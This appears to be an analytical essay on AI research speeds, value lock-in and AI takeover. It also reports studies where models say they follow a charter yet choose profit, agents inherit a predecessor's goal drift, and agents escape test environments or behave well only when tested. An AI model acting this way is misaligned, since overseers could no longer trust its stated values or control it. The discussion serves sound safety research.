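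Nobody has measured the speeds of capabilities and safety research side by side. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic covers capabilities on well-specified tasks, and there is no equivalent estimate for safety. If AI had doubled the productivity of capabilities research but made safety research only 1.5 times as productive, the safety tax would have risen by a third. OpenAI writes in its September report that it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace.

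Wehner recommends giving more safety problems a score that AI can improve, and going by his numbers, this would probably help more than anything else. One risk, familiar from interpretability, is that an agent rewarded for finding planted problems could become excellent at that without catching many more real ones.

### The order so far

No single answer fits every kind of work, because a tool comes first only if it is ready when people need it.

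| Work | What agents can do | What people can check | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Write computer-checked proofs of famous theorems | Every step, automatically | Verification |
| Software with exact requirements | A lot, with uneven reliability | Most of it, if someone pays for tests and proofs | Roughly level |
| AI research inside companies | Nearly half of tasks of two to four hours | Some actions and some reasoning | Autonomy |
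| Decisions that need judgement | Less than people, but improving | Mostly what experts have time to read | Neither |
| Keeping to limits on AI development | Make capable models cheaper to train | Large data centres, and companies that let inspectors in | Autonomy |

AI research inside companies is the most worrying case. Agents there already do several times as many hours of work as people, some have broken out of their test environments, and no available method can show that a model has no hidden problem. So autonomy has come first where it can most affect what arrives next, though only in part, because people still choose the research questions and step in often. How long they keep doing so probably depends on how quickly AI's judgement improves, and AI would also need that judgement to do the hardest safety research.

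## Whether an early outcome could become permanent

Agents that nobody can fully inspect already do much of the work inside leading AI companies. If people learn to inspect them within ten years, the delay may no longer matter by 2100. It would matter for much longer only if something prevented later generations from changing the early outcome. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it possible to prevent such changes for millions of years, but they leave open how likely anyone is to do so.

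### How an institution could last a million years

The argument starts with storing an institution's goal in enough detail to apply it to cases its founders never considered. The goal might be to make decisions democratically, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or to honour a particular religion. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw, but an AI system could spend years discussing hard cases with the founders. Later generations could then restart a stored copy and ask how their rules apply to a new problem.

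The next step is to keep the stored goal intact. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Once a year the institution compares the copies and replaces any that disagrees with the majority. The majority vote fails only if at least two copies fail in the same year. If p is one in a million, the chance is

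3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10^(−12)

or about three in a trillion. Over a million years, a single copy would have a 63% chance of failing, while the three together would have a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, the yearly chance falls to about one in 100,000 trillion.

The calculation depends on the failures being independent. A meteor could destroy all three copies if they were in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of ruining every copy at once would be over 300 times as likely as a failed vote, and adding copies wouldn't protect against it. Copies of an AI system also share any flaw in its design, so if the system misunderstood its founders, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding.

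Third, the institution needs AI systems that actually pursue the goal. Human officials and soldiers have their own aims, whereas AI systems might not. But the AI systems would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest returning systems to a tested state often, and asking a fresh copy of the original to judge important decisions. Several systems with different experience could also vote on these decisions. If three systems each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority vote lowers the chance of a wrong decision to 2.8%. If the same argument would mislead all three, the chance stays at 10%. A very cautious institution could ban the study of any idea that might change its systems' goals, or stop technological progress altogether.

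The last step is to remove what has usually ended regimes or changed their values.

| Source of change | What might remove it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | A world government, or weapons that strongly favour defenders | No world government has ever existed |
| Ageing and death | AI systems that don't age | Sandberg's analysis suggests the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing |
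| New technology | One group controls it, or little remains to invent | Nobody knows how long that would take |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI soldiers, police and workers | The AI systems have to stay loyal |
| Natural disasters | Copies in many places, and energy that doesn't depend on sunlight | Some disasters could affect the whole planet, though these are very rare |

Preventing rebellion might be expensive. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could do roughly as many calculations as a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world economy. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would cut that to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since a dominant institution would mainly need to stop people building very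 destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

They consider the steps on storage and outside threats solid. They are less sure about alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) and preventing drift, because they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel, and could end if the society met a powerful alien civilisation.

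### From ten years in power to permanent power

MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Some of the mechanisms he describes give people more control over the future. Rulers could live indefinitely, or choose the values of the beings that come after them. A dictator who could design citizens never to want to rebel wouldn't need to watch them. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

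An early outcome would also be harder to disrupt if rivals disappeared, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could take territory. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely, even if nobody intended the arrangement to be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could keep enforcing agreements even if both sides came to regret them.

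A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure another 20 years, then uses those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a falling risk leads to permanence depends on how quickly it falls. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and the periods double in length, starting at ten years. The government has a 35% chance of still being in power after ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance after 20 periods, or about ten million years. It will eventually lose power, even though its risk per year keeps shrinking. But if the risk per period also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

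MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the far future will be either very good or worthless, and the two look equally likely today. A one-third fall in variance would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer could put the chance of the good outcome at either 79% or 21%. That would be a huge change for one century, but much would remain undecided.

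He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as a few people gaining control of the world or the first claims on space. He bases the estimate on his own judgement rather than on data. He also points out that an AI takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation run by AI. Anyone who considers that outcome a permanent disaster already accepts that events this century can affect how good civilisation is in the far future, as well as whether it exists.

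### Decay and competition

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life leads to stable values or control of the world. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he notes that cities, clubs and nations outlive their members and still change their values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely.

Large institutions may also decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how software becomes harder to change as engineers add features, until the owners replace the whole system. He sees similar problems in legal codes and empires, and asks whether a world government would have them too, though he doesn't claim to know. The evidence on companies is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but they are no more likely than young ones to disappear in a given year.

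An institution willing to stagnate could avoid many of the changes that cause this decay, and it could go back to an old copy of its software. But a copy stored for 500 years would have to learn the history it had missed before it could judge a new case, and what it learned might change its goals. Decay also doesn't guarantee collapse. A badly run firm usually loses its customers to a better one, but a world government would have no competitor. Hanson's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that such an institution would pursue its founders' goals well than to doubt that it could last.

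Competition may be a greater threat to permanence. In principle, AI systems with very different goals could all compete equally well by gathering resources first and pursuing their goals later. Their values would then not affect who wins. But a group that cares about its values has to check that each new generation of AI shares them, and a less careful group can skip the checks. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and checking slows the careful group's growth from 10% a year to 9%. After 500 years, the careful group has only about 1% of their combined resources.

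A dominant institution could prevent this by banning rivals, and strong defences could let the careful group keep what it had. Neither would help if several powers could still conquer one another.

Holden Karnofsky, whose discussion Finnveden and colleagues cite, listed lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thought military competition was the source of change most likely to persist despite advanced technology. But he argued that this competition might make the long run predictable if the most ambitious and aggressive beings kept winning. He also thought the century would still be extremely important without lock-in, because people might hand the world over to something very unlike themselves.

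If competition always favours the same values, though, the final result doesn't depend on early events. That result would be permanent, as the bleak form of convergence predicts, and developing interpretability first would at most change when it arrived.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue against expecting constant change. If society has even a small chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99.99% after 10,000. Permanence therefore seems likely in the very long run, but it may begin thousands of years from now, when it may no longer matter whether interpretability came before autonomous agents.

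Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. MacAskill has proposed that humanity spend a long period reflecting before it makes irreversible choices, with institutions strong enough to limit competition in the meantime. Hanson replies that such institutions could themselves lock in values. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet. He thought it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. A coalition would make it harder for one ruler to impose their values, but Hanson's objection would still apply if the coalition had no rivals.

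### Whether AI goals stay fixed

Experiments on current models give some evidence about how easily an AI's goals change. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to choose which trading ship to send in a fictional world. They trained one model first on invented documents about a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

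The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 2% of the examples (164) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. When the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning, it sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

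Other studies have found that the effects of early training last. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), the first round of training on example conversations largely sets a model's values, and later training on people's preferences changes them little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained at the start on more positive writing about AI remained better aligned after identical later training. These findings are compatible with those of Baines and colleagues if early values survive later training that is neutral towards them but not training that opposes them.

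Developers may be able to make a model's values more resistant to later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and accepting correction, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader tests of alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model hadn't gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

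The charter experiment doesn't refute the argument for stability, because an institution that wanted to last would forbid hostile retraining of its AI systems and keep an untouched copy. But the experiment does show that the institution couldn't confirm its systems' loyalty by asking them about their values. It would have to test how they behaved when loyalty meant giving up something they valued, or examine their internals to identify their goals.

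An AI system can also drift from its assigned goal after taking over another system's work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit at a simulated hedge fund, then sent them messages urging greener investments. Nearly all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, many continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Even so, restoring an AI system to its original state might not undo the drift if the system then reads records left by a predecessor that had drifted.

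### When alignment works and when it fails

Stable AI institutions are possible only if alignment works, whereas an AI takeover would happen because alignment had failed. Both can be serious risks because nobody knows yet whether alignment will work, but adding up the risks requires some care.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment works in time. If it works, there is a 10% chance that someone uses it to make a bad arrangement permanent. If it fails, there is a 50% chance of a permanent takeover. The total risk is

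(0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 26%

Raising the chance that alignment works to 80% lowers the total risk of a permanent bad outcome to 18%. But if the chance of misuse were 60% instead of 10%, the same improvement would raise the total from 56% to 58%. In this example, better alignment reduces the risk only if misuse is less likely than takeover would have been had alignment failed.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier kind of alignment, because AI at about human level would be enough and its values would only have to be close to those of an institution's founders. They add that a dominant institution could use slow, expensive alignment methods, because it could ban faster rivals. But the institution would first have to become dominant, and until then it might have to rely on AI that developers had aligned in a hurry.

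If alignment fails and an AI takes over, it would have a similar problem keeping its own successors loyal. Human loss of control could then be permanent even if the AI's goals, and so the values governing the world, drifted for millions of years.

### The missing link to the order of arrival

None of these arguments depends on whether interpretability or verification arrives late, so a permanent institution might be possible whatever order the capabilities arrive in. Even if some permanent outcome were certain, the order would matter only if it changed which outcome was likely, and showing that it does would require at least four further premises.

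| Premise | Reason to accept it | Reason to doubt it | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several different permanent outcomes are possible | AI could preserve many kinds of goal | Competition or moral reflection might always lead to the same one | Fairly high |
| A late tool changes which one happens | Nobody detects a disloyal system, or rivals can't check an agreement | Other tests might work, or leaders might ignore the tool | Moderate |
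| The outcome settles before people can use the tool | Early power can help secure later power | Lasting control might take centuries to build | Uncertain |
| Nobody with power later reverses it | Rulers often try to entrench themselves | They might change their minds or keep options open | High after a takeover, otherwise uncertain |

If each premise has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

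The charter experiment gives the second premise some support, because conversation alone didn't reveal the change in the model's behaviour. A company that relied on conversation could have released a system whose priorities differed from those it professed. But a simple test in which the charter and profit conflicted revealed the change without interpretability. The premise is strongest for a system that recognises such tests and behaves well only during them.

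Competition between countries is the most plausible way that a delay in verification tools could have a permanent effect. Rivals that can't check each other's compliance may race instead of agreeing to limits. MacAskill thinks very rapid AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If one country won that race, a verification tool that arrived afterwards couldn't help rivals agree to limits, because no rival would be strong enough to bargain. The tool could still help citizens check their own government, if the government let them.

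The third premise, about timing, has the least support. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a society might become stable gradually over hundreds of years, and they don't claim that highly stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists. A tool that arrived 20 years late could still affect most of that gradual process. Escape velocity would shorten the time available, and is one way the toy model's ten-year limit on escape could arise. MacAskill supports the idea of escape velocity with cases of rulers who purged their opponents and extended their power. Those cases show that people would probably try to make their power last, but not that AI would let them secure each new period of power before the previous one ended.
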